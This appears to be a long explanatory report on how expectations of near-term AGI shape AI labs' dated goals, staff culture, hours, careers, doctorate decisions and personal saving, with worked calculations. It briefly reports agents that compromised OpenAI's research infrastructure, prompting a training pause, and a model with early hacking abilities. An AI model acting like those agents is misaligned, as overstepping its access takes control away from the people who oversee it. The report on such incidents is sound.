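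Anthropic is also trying to bring about the event that triggers these precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The company has committed $895.4 billion to computing power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects to grow much more, and faster AI research is one way to do that.

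### Google DeepMind's assumption and Microsoft's contract

Google DeepMind has used a date as a planning assumption. In an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, its researchers considered it plausible that by 2030 AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Even a 15% chance of AGI by 2030 would give a safety team good reason to prepare measures it can put in place quickly. The assumption is more robust than a forecast because the preparation wouldn't prove to be a mistake just because AGI arrived in 2035.

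OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once tied Microsoft's rights to the achievement of AGI rather than to a date. OpenAI's board could decide that the company had achieved AGI, after which Microsoft's rights would not cover the technology. Both companies therefore had a large financial interest in how AGI was defined, though nobody could define it precisely.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. AGI has since lost even that role in the contract, as Brockman noted before Astra's launch. A calendar date is a crude substitute for a milestone, but both companies can agree on when it has arrived.

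### What dated goals do well and how they go wrong

A public date gives a lab a reason to report its progress. OpenAI might have published its intervention rates anyway, but the September deadline made it awkward to publish nothing. Greenblatt thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction at all, since most companies hadn't. His checkpoints show how much people can learn before a deadline if someone works out the steps in between. A date also helps teams within a company that depend on each other. For example, people ordering chips for 2028 need some idea of what the models will be able to do with them.

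One risk of a dated goal is that it becomes easier to meet as the deadline approaches. Even if nobody cheats, people who have worked towards a goal for a year will tend to prefer the reading of "intern" that they have achieved. OpenAI could reduce this problem for its March 2028 goal by publishing a pass mark now and asking outsiders to do the grading. For example, it could set aside fifty research projects that its staff have finished but not published, give the system the same starting information the staff had, and have outside researchers compare the results without knowing which came from people.

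Companies may also end up measuring what is easy to count. AI spending, running time and lines of code all rise when staff use more AI, whether or not the research gets better. Anthropic doesn't reward its engineers for writing more lines, which removes one incentive to inflate that count.

A target date can also conflict with safety. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra further because of early evidence that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI still announced in early September that it had reached its intern goal on time. The date evidently didn't prevent a pause, which is encouraging, though the goal was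 probably within reach by then.

The August restrictions slowed OpenAI less than the drop in Astra-class work suggests, because researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A safety rule that covers one model may therefore delay that model but have little effect on when the lab reaches its next milestone.

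The conflict will probably be sharper in 2028. Kahn reported that Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". OpenAI wrote the same day that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that proceeding must depend on keeping humans in control. It gave March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher, but no test for whether humans would still have enough control to proceed.

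## How the expectation shows at work

OpenAI's staff had rituals about AGI several years before the company had target dates for it. At the 2022 holiday party, Sutskever, then chief scientist, led them in chanting "Feel the AGI!", as Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic a year later. In the early days he stood on tables to give speeches about the coming science-fiction future, according to Josh Achiam, who joined in 2017 and is now the company's chief futurist. Achiam's recollection appeared in techyes' *Ilya Sutskever would get up on tables to give speeches* during Musk's battle with Altman over OpenAI.

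Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives for her book *Empire of AI*. According to The Nation (2025), the book describes two corporate retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden figure representing a deceitful superintelligence. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) recounts from the book that he told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Entering the bunker would be optional. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its builders would need protection. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an article in which two more of Hao's sources confirmed the bunker talk, so it was probably more than a one-off joke.

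Most of the people at OpenAI in mid-2025 never saw any of this, because they joined after Sutskever left in May 2024. The company had a little over 1,000 people that month and more than 3,000 a year later, according to *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for that year.

Job titles still use the vocabulary. Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don't Apply. We're Not a Typical Company* (2026) notes that Fidji Simo is chief executive of AGI deployment, and Axios reports that the researcher Lilian Weng joined in 2026 to lead work on recursive self-improvement. Once AGI is in an executive's title, salespeople and lawyers have to use the word whether or not they expect AGI, so hearing it often at OpenAI is weak evidence of what anyone there believes.

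### Dread and jokes at Anthropic

Anthropic had 160 employees when the journalist Kevin Roose spent several weeks there in 2023. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, he described dread as a dominant theme. One employee routinely had trouble falling asleep because he was worried about AI. Another said over lunch that there was a 20% chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, and a history of the atomic bomb was popular among the staff.

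Kaplan told Roose that nobody had set out to create this mood. He said many people arrived sceptical of long-term dangers and changed their minds when they saw how fast the models were improving. If that was typical, it suggests that lab staff expect AGI early because of what they see at work, rather than because labs attract people who already expect it. But Roose also found that many early hires were effective altruists, whose movement was worried about AI long before most people were, so many of them must have been worried before they joined.

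Roose's calmest interviewee was Ben Mann, a co-founder who was "not too concerned". Mann seemed out of place at first, but after spending more time at the company, Roose decided that many of the staff, like Mann, worried obsessively about alignment and also thought it could be solved.

The fear remained in September 2026, when Anthropic was many times larger. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was agreeing with a colleague who had just resigned.

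Staff can also joke about the expectation. Steven Levy's Wired feature *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born* describes a January 2025 meeting where an engineer said he had asked Claude about a problem his team was stuck on and got an uninspiring answer. He then told Claude to pretend it was an AGI designing itself, and the second answer was far better. Several people shouted "AGI!" as a joke, which works only among people who half expect to say it seriously one day.

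Amodei gives his staff candid talks, known as the "Dario vision quest", about where the company is heading. He told a podcast that he is "unfiltered" inside the company, according to Fortune (2026). He prefers to call what is happening "the AI exponential". His co-founder Jack Clark mentions the singularity in passing in his newsletter, where he writes about what will happen to prices "as we get deeper into" it.

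OpenAI and Anthropic have had by far the most detailed coverage of this kind. At Google, the most visible sign of the expectation in 2026 was Hassabis's change of jobs. In August, Axios reported that he was giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, with a focus on the future of AGI. The move shows how the most senior person there wants to spend his time, but little about how the rest of the staff feel. It is hard to say even that much about Meta and xAI.

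### What a month is worth

Suppose an engineer expects to work for another thirty years. Three months of parental leave would take up 0.8% of her remaining career. If she instead thinks AGI will arrive in two years and that her work will hardly matter afterwards, the same leave would take up 12.5% of the time she has left to make a difference. Even if she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the average is 6.7%, eight times the share in the thirty-year case.

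Competition between labs adds to the pressure. The Information reports that many researchers think it matters which lab reaches recursive self-improvement first. An employee who agrees, and who believes her lab is more careful than its rivals, will think that a lost week gives a less careful lab a week's head start.

The sum assumes that an exhausted person does as much good work as a rested one. It also counts all the months before AGI equally, but an employee who expects the last few months to be the most dangerous has a reason to take her holiday now. If the predicted date slips by a year, as Musk's repeatedly has, she will have to decide whether to sprint for another year.

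French-Owen cut short his paternity leave to help launch Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a team of about seventeen built in seven weeks in spring 2025. Most nights he was up until eleven or midnight, his newborn woke him at 5:30, and he was back in the office at seven. He also worked most weekends, and called it the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade. But he said OpenAI was rushing because the models had become really useful for coding and it felt pressure to launch a coding agent. The experience reminded him of Y Combinator, the start-up programme, where founders have worked like this since long before anyone there expected AGI.

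He also gave an ordinary reason for OpenAI's secrecy, which was outside scrutiny. He couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and the company split its internal chat into workspaces with different permissions. News stories about OpenAI regularly appeared before the company had told its own staff, and strangers ran bots to spot unreleased features. Any famous consumer company faces this kind of scrutiny. Anthropic's redaction of METR's report is a better example of secrecy caused by short timelines, because the company was worried about speeding up other developers.

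The evidence that slow projects lose support is thinner. French-Owen reported that OpenAI "changes direction on a dime", that it had no research roadmap for the next quarter when he arrived, and that researchers tended not to work on problems they considered boring or solved. A short timeline would encourage all of this, but so would fast growth and a culture that lets researchers choose their own problems. AI agents have also revived some slow projects. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors at Anthropic. Nobody would have assigned a person to this work, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken one person four years.

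### Hours, burnout and who is racing whom

In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that top AI researchers and executives were working 80 to 100 hours a week. Someone who works 100 hours and sleeps eight hours a night has twelve hours a week left for everything else. *How Employers Can Win in the AI Talent Race*, a summary by the recruiter Talentfoot, reports that many compared the work to being at war and some joked about a "0-0-2" schedule, midnight to midnight with a two-hour break at the weekend. It lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the employers.

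PYMNTS's headline, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, overstates how common these hours are. The original article, Olson and Bobrowsky's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025), is about a core group of researchers and executives. French-Owen found that some OpenAI teams sprinted constantly, while others monitored long training runs or worked at a steadier pace. Nobody seems to have published average hours for a whole lab, or a burnout rate.

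Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher in the Journal's article, said, "We're basically trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years." He had given up social media and got the same kick from reading colleagues' theories on the company's internal chat. He seems both to believe the next two years are special and to love his job.

The article's timing helps separate the effect of expecting AGI soon from the effect of competition. Wiblin recalls that talk of AGI was at a low point that month. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, had just called AI agents "slop" and thought making them work would take another decade. If people worked long hours mainly because they expected AGI very soon, those hours should have eased at least a little that autumn, but people were working as hard as ever. Two months later Karpathy had reversed himself, writing that he had "never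 felt this much behind as a programmer".

This is some evidence that competition can keep hours long even when talk of AGI adds little. It isn't a clean test, because the industry's mood may have turned without changing minds at Anthropic, where Batson was still talking about two years. Habits and deadlines also outlast a change of mood.

Nathan Lambert described a similar experience. He was training openly available models at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, when he wrote in Interconnects' *Burning out* that the Journal's opening captured how the past year or two had felt. He compared it with Apple, which once set up programmes to save the marriages of engineers who were working extremely long hours and constantly travelling to China. Lambert thought similar damage was "surely playing out in AI", which is plausible, though it was only his suspicion.

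Fear of dismissal also makes people work long hours. According to TechSpot's summary of a 2026 BBC report, a former OpenAI employee recalled working weekends, being called to frequent "crisis meetings" and facing "super cut-throat" reviews after which people could abruptly lose their jobs. OpenAI had encouraged other companies to try a four-day week that year, but the employee never saw OpenAI try one. OpenAI did not respond to the BBC.

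Pay is harder to assess. One researcher in the Journal's article had made a lot of money but had no time to enjoy it and took no holidays. More money seems a poor reason for someone already rich to skip every holiday, so belief, ambition or loyalty to colleagues must also play a part. But most lab staff aren't that rich, and many hold equity whose value depends on their company keeping up with its rivals.

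French-Owen thought the stakes at OpenAI felt high because it was trying to build AGI, hundreds of millions of people already relied on its product, and it was competing "in the biggest arena in the world". An employee who works late on a Saturday probably couldn't say how much each reason contributed. Ordinary competition probably explains most of the long hours, and expecting AGI probably explains more of the dread and of the reluctance to stop working after getting rich.

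### "To put myself out of a job"

AI now does a large part of lab staff's own work, so they have less need to imagine automated research than they did in 2023. In Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey, more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work to Claude. By January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any code for over two months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he submitted 22 code changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

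"I have never had this much joy day to day in my work," Cherny told Nolan. He also had Claude chase colleagues who hadn't updated their spreadsheets. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that programming "always sucked" and that he was glad it was over. Both men work for companies that sell coding agents, but there is little reason to doubt that they meant it. In the 2025 survey, staff said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves.

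Others felt they had lost something. Whether people mind the change seems to depend on which part of the job they liked. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), which also drew on interviews with 53 of the respondents, someone who had programmed for 25 years called it "the end of an era for me", because feeling competent at programming was a core part of their satisfaction at work. Another found prompting Claude all day neither fun nor fulfilling. A third had expected to feel scared or bored by this point but was excited instead, because they had discovered that they enjoyed the result and not the coding.

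Some colleagues also talk to each other less. One employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff no longer came with questions, but admitted that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed reported no change in how their teams worked together. In June 2026 another Anthropic employee described the old office as "a gift economy of small favors", in which asking for help with a script created a little debt and a little mutual awareness. Claude is faster and creates no debt, the employee said, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". OpenAI's emptier office hours suggest something similar has happened there.

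The most troubling worry in the interviews is that engineers who no longer write their own code are losing the skills they need to check Claude's. One engineer cared less about getting rusty than about losing the ability to use AI safely for important tasks. Some now solve certain problems by hand to stay sharp, even when they know Claude could do it. That may work for people who learned to program without AI, but not for those who never did. The loss of these skills is also a problem for OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, which rely on people to supervise automated research.

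Some staff feel they are working towards their own replacement. One engineer said in 2025 that going to work each day felt like trying "to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but thought AI would eventually do everything and make "me and many others irrelevant". In Anthropic's 2026 account of automating its research, an employee described days when everything works and "I can't help but think nothing I do matters", and others when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

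These accounts aren't representative. The 2025 survey wasn't anonymous, so people may have been kinder about their employer's product. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who agreed, and they probably had stronger feelings about Claude than most. It also chose which quotations to publish in 2026, though it included gloomy ones that a company interested only in selling coding tools might have left out.

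Automation hasn't obviously given anyone more free time. Respondents in 2025 reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of tasks and producing considerably more, and Anthropic couldn't tell where the saved time went. One economic reason to expect this is that if an hour of work now produces three times as much, taking an hour off means giving up three times as much output. Someone who thinks they have only two productive years left will feel that loss more than most.

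### Is it a religion?

People inside and outside the labs have used religious language about AGI and the companies building it. A researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would "bring about a rapture", and that the group meant this literally. *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* (Bellan, 2025) presents AGI as the industry's belief system and OpenAI as its "chief evangelist". A report on Amodei's leadership by Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati is titled *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*.

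The comparison does explain some things. A group that expects a world-changing event needs to keep its members committed while they wait, and chants and burned effigies do that well. Newcomers to Anthropic who arrive sceptical and come to believe, as Kaplan described, sound like converts. The company also tests for commitment. According to Meyer's *Mission as Management*, every candidate has a culture interview, whatever the job, and only staff who have been there for at least 30 days and finished several stages of training may conduct it. One sample question is whether the candidate would accept losing the value of their stock if Anthropic decided not to release models because it couldn't guarantee they were safe. Candidates give nothing up by saying yes at the interview, so this is a weaker test than it looks, but new staff learn from it what their colleagues are supposed to care about.

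The comparison with religion fits badly in other places. The researcher who spoke of a rapture was describing a group of colleagues, not the company. The effigy stood for an AI that deceives its makers, which is a recognised research problem, and the bunker was meant to protect scientists from governments. Believers have also changed their minds when the evidence changed. Sutskever, who led the chanting, now thinks AI able to learn as well as a person could be twenty years away. Hubinger publicly criticised his employer's preparations while still working there, which sects rarely tolerate.

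The comparison also doesn't fit the many people who treat a lab as a good place to build software. French-Owen joined OpenAI to learn how models are trained, work with talented people and launch a great product. He found that research, product and sales teams worked on very different time horizons, and that the people who had been there longest were most likely to see the company as a research lab or a nonprofit. On the product side, people measured success in subscriptions, and many of the engineers came from Meta. He saw more safety work on hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons than on an intelligence explosion.

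Calling a belief religious also leaves open whether it is true, since people can chant about something that will happen. The labs' forecasts include dates and abilities that anyone can eventually check, and AI already does much of the work that staff in 2023 worried it would one day do.

Lab employees more often compare their work to the Manhattan Project. French-Owen thinks OpenAI started out like Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, and Roose heard the same comparison at Anthropic. It explains the secrecy, the long hours, the fear that a rival will get there first and the unease about succeeding, without requiring anyone to have faith. But Los Alamos had a single customer and no share price, while an engineer at a lab today may spend part of the day building a system she thinks could end the world and the rest working on its subscription page.

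## Career decisions

A wrong guess about when AGI will arrive is harder to make up for in a career decision than in a smaller one, such as skipping a holiday. It can mean never taking a degree, or spending five years training in a skill that AI then makes worthless. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2025), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who works at Anthropic, quotes someone who expected AGI in three years but planned to finish a PhD in two, do a postdoc and then apply for faculty jobs. He uses the quotation to urge scientists to apply their beliefs to their careers.

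### What a five-year doctorate costs

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that AGI arrives within *T* years is:

chance = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*m*)

With a median forecast of three years, the chance that AGI arrives before a student finishes a five-year doctorate is 69%, compared with 29% for a median of ten years. Her decision also depends on how much the training would help her if AGI came later. The last two columns show how many times more valuable the doctorate must make each later year of her work to match starting work now. The calculation leaves out retirement and gives no value to work done after AGI arrives.

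| Median time to AGI | Chance of AGI before graduation | Gain needed if research during the doctorate is worth nothing | Gain needed if it is worth half as much as ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69% | 3.2x | 2.1x |
| 5 years | 50% | 2x | 1.5x |
| 10 years | 29% | 1.4x | 1.2x |

A doctorate could easily make someone 1.4 times as useful. A threefold gain is much less common, though possible for someone who couldn't get a research job without the degree.

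The yearly chance of AGI probably isn't constant, since progress may slow if AGI doesn't arrive by about 2030, as 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* also argues. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives at a random time in the next five years, and that otherwise it takes 25 years. A student who starts work now has an average of 13.75 working years before AGI, and one who first does a five-year doctorate has an average of 10. The doctorate then has to make her only about 1.4 times as useful per year to justify the delay. With a constant yearly chance and the same 50% risk of AGI before graduation, it would have to make her twice as useful. The doctorate has to add less in this example because, if AGI doesn't arrive in the first five years, she has 20 years to use her training.

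Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, did a similar calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). He used a Metaculus forecast with a median of July 2027 and found that delaying a career by six years would preserve 45% of its value. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled someone's impact. He thought forecasts like this were unreliable, and took this as a reason to spread the probability more widely and worry less about the median.

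Lawsen also objected to treating a doctorate as a delay, because doctoral students do research and some of it matters. A student can also drop out if AGI starts to look closer, which is easier than getting into a programme later. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives more weight to the length of the commitment, which it puts at three to seven years depending on the country, and argues that students learn slowly because they may wait years to find out whether a project worked.

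Lawsen was right that personal fit can matter more than a change in the median AGI forecast from, say, 25 years to 20. But his title is too strong for people who expect AGI as soon as many lab staff do. The gain a doctorate must bring to be worthwhile more than doubles when the median falls from ten years to three.

### Students who left university

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she was concerned she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, which cites an August 2025 Forbes article. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Her decision makes more sense if she thought she could help reduce the risk, and would have to do it soon, than if she thought AGI would kill everyone whatever she did.

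Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate quoted in the same article, argued that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, every year at college is a year lost from a short career. He thought full automation of the economy was perhaps five or six years away. On that forecast, someone starting a four-year degree in 2025 would have one or two working years after graduation, compared with five or six if they started work immediately. To make up for the lost years, the degree would have to make each working year three to five times as valuable.

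The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely, because problems such as made-up answers and reasoning errors remained unsolved. His point about reasoning looks weaker after a year in which AI solved hundreds of open mathematics problems. But leaving university is risky even if Marcus is only partly right, since a student who leaves may spend decades in a job market where employers still ask for degrees.

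Joshua Clymer left Columbia University for a gap year in autumn 2022, during his second year, and went to the Center for AI Safety. He told Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* that he probably wouldn't go back to Columbia. A colleague at the center had left Stanford because AI was developing so fast. Clymer expected AI to replace most jobs within two decades, which is not a short timeline by lab standards. Two more years at Columbia would have taken up about a tenth of that time. His stronger reason for leaving was to help prevent a catastrophe while he still could.

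He also told a former classmate, "You're not going to have a computer science job." The prediction was premature, since AI companies still employed thousands of programmers three years later, though AI wrote most of their code.

Blair and Clymer belong to the AI safety community, and neither left university to join a frontier lab. Journalists found them because their stories were unusual. An undergraduate due to finish in 2028 described a more ordinary dilemma in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*. The student cited forecasts of AGI before 2030 as a reason to consider dropping out, but also worried that AI would make programming jobs scarce well before then.

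Surveys mostly pick up this second worry. In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 American college students from an opt-in online panel, and 16% said they had already changed their major or field of study because of AI. But a student can switch from programming to nursing without having any view about AGI. Enrolment figures don't show people's reasons either. If fewer people started doctorates in 2027, the cause could be expectations about AGI, funding cuts or high pay in industry. The evidence about students who leave because of timelines comes from individual stories.

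### Changing jobs and subjects

Sohl-Dickstein says he is one of the academics who now work in industry. His slides list the attractions as greater influence over the future, access to the newest problems, more resources and, in brackets, more money. Only the first has much to do with timelines, since the other three would appeal to many scientists even if AGI were fifty years away. He described two to five years as the consensus timeline in San Francisco's AI labs, and told his audience to plan as if they had that long "to contribute intellectually to the world".

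He also concluded that a project should take less time than AI needs to improve substantially, because otherwise it would be quicker to wait and do the work with a better model. He admitted that this was bad for slow, open-ended exploration. It could also be bad advice for the many scientists whose research AI can't speed up much, such as those who have to follow patients for ten years.

Sohl-Dickstein's most radical claim is that no career is safe any more, so people should pursue whichever option has the biggest upside. AGI may well disrupt a professorship as badly as a start-up, but the argument only holds if AGI comes soon. If it doesn't, someone who gave up a professorship may end up unemployed when they would otherwise still have a job. Sohl-Dickstein also works for a company that benefits when talented academics find the argument convincing.

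Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, says he moved to working on AI directly because timelines shortened. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, he recalled that in 2015 or 2016, after OpenAI was founded and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion Go player, the organisation had urged people to work on AI. He kept building the effective altruism movement at the time, because it suited his skills and its members could switch to AI later if necessary.

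Todd now "almost" wishes he had taken the advice himself, because many of the people who did are senior in AI safety or government. His regret is a good argument for starting early, but not against long training, since those people are influential partly because they had ten years to become good at their jobs.

Expecting AGI can also lead someone to stop working. Sharon Korinek, who used to do senior finance work for private companies, told Marketplace that she hadn't returned to an office job because she no longer saw the point. Her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, agreed.

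### Leaving a lab because AGI is near

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. The decision was urgent because he expected AGI soon and couldn't assume that OpenAI would have decades to improve before its behaviour mattered. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him his equity.

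Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI at around the same time, but he didn't resign over it. OpenAI fired him in 2024, alleging that he had leaked information, which he disputed.

Some recent resignations have had other causes. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on Google DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 over a deal that let the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several other employees had publicly given the same reason. Someone can object to military uses of today's models without expecting AGI soon, so we can infer little about timelines from these resignations.

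### The moves of summer 2026

Three well-known researchers changed jobs within about ten days, though only one of them gave the approach of AGI as a reason. In the last week of July, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to rejoin OpenAI. On August 5, Google announced that Hassabis would hand over daily control of Google DeepMind and that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, would leave to start a company. Axios treated the changes at Google as the clearest institutional sign yet that the people who built modern AI saw something extraordinary coming, and cited Weng's move as further evidence.

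Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that, in that context, he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Google published his message with one from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Hassabis also planned to spend more time on his drug discovery company.

Hassabis's belief that AGI is near only partly explains why Google changed its management that week. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines, and engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from DeepMind's London office to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this. Hassabis may also have given up less than the announcement suggested, because his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was already running DeepMind day to day, according to Peers in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*.

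Dean's company, Discovery Loop, plans to automate scientific research by having AI propose experiments, run them and learn from the results thousands of times. It will first use the system to improve its own AI. The plan assumes AI can do research, but Dean didn't tie it to a date for AGI. GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave* reports that the idea came together only in the weeks before he left. Pichai said Dean left because he wanted to try something new after 27 years at Google.

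Weng left Thinking Machines because of her health. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any time in her life, and wanted a more predictable job with a narrower scope, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement. She publicly cited stress and workload, though she may well have chosen recursive self-improvement because she thinks it is close.

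Lesser-known employees who left Google also had ordinary motives. Employees told Nolan about aggressive poaching, burnout, frustration at being behind and the hope of getting equity in a rival before it went public. At Thinking Machines, 13 of the 42 founding members had left by May, as Meta and OpenAI offered huge pay packages.

Turnover figures like these are poor evidence of when staff expect AGI. Someone who expects it in two years might move to the lab she thinks will get there first, or stay put because settling in elsewhere would take six months of that time. Short timelines could therefore raise or lower turnover, so researchers would have to ask people why they moved or stayed.

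### Act now or train for later

Todd's compromise is to plan for AGI to arrive somewhat later than the earliest plausible date. He sees a good case for acting as if it will come very soon, since the world will be least prepared if AGI arrives in 2028. Work aimed at that possibility may therefore matter most, and people can usually change plans if AGI comes later. But a first-year student can do little before 2028, and Todd thinks that after ten years of working her way up in government she might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much. He would have young people put more weight on the 2030s, while established people, who have less to gain from further training, can concentrate on the next few years.

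A commenter on Lawsen's post made the best numerical case for urgency. The AI safety field is growing, so each additional person matters less as time passes. The commenter estimated that a year of work now is worth three to ten times as much as a year of work in ten years. Growth of 10% to 20% a year, which the commenter expected even in later years, would alone make it worth 2.6 to 6.2 times as much. Faster growth now could raise that figure. So could the need to do some research in sequence, since a hundred people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten.

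With a median of three years and a constant yearly chance, there is a 10% chance that AGI still won't have arrived in ten years. When the two estimates are combined, a year of the trained official's work would be worth between 0.1 and 3.3 times as much as a year of the student's work now, which doesn't clearly favour either option. With a ten-year median, the range is 0.5 to 17, which favours training. Both ranges overstate the value of training, because most people who join a government never become a hundred times as influential.

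Ryan Kidd worried that newcomers to AI safety were dropping everything to work on short-timeline projects without the skills to contribute much. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, he suggested that they write down their probabilities for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make a separate plan for each year, estimate how much good each plan would do, and follow the one with the highest product of probability and impact. Suppose a new graduate gives 2027 a 40% chance and 2042 a 25% chance, and thinks she could do ten times as much good with the 2042 plan. The 2042 plan then scores 2.5 and the 2027 plan 0.4. The 2027 plan would score higher only if work in that scenario were more than six times as valuable for some other reason, such as a shortage of people.

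The main dispute is whether short-timeline work would be worth six times as much as work for longer timelines. One reply to Kidd argued that being one of 300 researchers is more useful than being one of 1,500. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* objects that people would also have fewer ways to help. If AI research is automated very soon, governments will have hardly adopted AI or agreed any binding rules, and the safety community will probably have more money than it can spend in time. A shortage of researchers therefore doesn't by itself show that short-timeline work is worth that much more.

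80,000 Hours has shifted its focus towards AI, which it calls a bet that might fail. Other advisers think some students should worry less about AGI for now. In *Letter to a PhD student*, the mathematician David Bessis accepts that the talk about AGI has some basis but thinks it shouldn't distract people who are still finding out whether they can do research. His advice is more reasonable for someone midway through a doctorate she enjoys than for someone deciding whether to start one.

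The philosopher Toby Ord's median estimate for the arrival of AI capable of transforming the world is 2038, but he can't rule it out within nine months. Wiblin reports Ord's warning that being this uncertain doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient timeline. Ord wants governments to prepare for early AI while also building institutions that take many years. A whole field can divide its efforts this way more easily than one person can, with experienced researchers focusing on the next two years while students train for the 2030s.

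People can also test a plan based on a short timeline before committing to it. Todd says people have moved into AI safety within months, often through fellowships of three months to two years, and that organisations need managers and communicators as well as researchers. He warns that many of the jobs are very competitive. A student can apply before leaving her course, and if nobody offers her a position, a short timeline is a much weaker reason to leave.

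## Saving, spending and giving

Someone who expects AGI in three years can use that forecast to justify either spending her savings or saving every dollar she can. The right choice depends on what she thinks AGI will do to the value of money. AI might kill everyone, in which case her savings would be wasted. It might make everyone so rich that nobody needs savings. Or it might take over most paid work, and savings would matter more than they do now because wages would fall and people would have to live on what they own.

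### A 30-year-old and her pension

A hypothetical 30-year-old has a spare dollar that she could spend or put in a pension. She gives a 20% chance to catastrophe, 50% to abundance, and 10% to a world where wages fall but capital earns a return. She gives the remaining 20% to an ordinary future, in which AI changes less than she expects and she retires at 65 much as people do today.

An extra dollar is worth half as much to her if she is twice as rich. She assumes she would be a hundred times as rich as now in the abundant future and half as rich as now in the low-wage one. Her savings grow tenfold in the first and fivefold in the second, though both figures are guesses. In the ordinary future, her savings earn 3% a year above inflation for 35 years.

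| Future | Chance | What a saved dollar becomes | Worth of each of those dollars to her | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | Nothing | – | 0 |
| Abundance | 50% | $10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Wages fall, capital pays | 10% | $5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary retirement | 20% | $2.80 | 1 | 0.56 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.61** |

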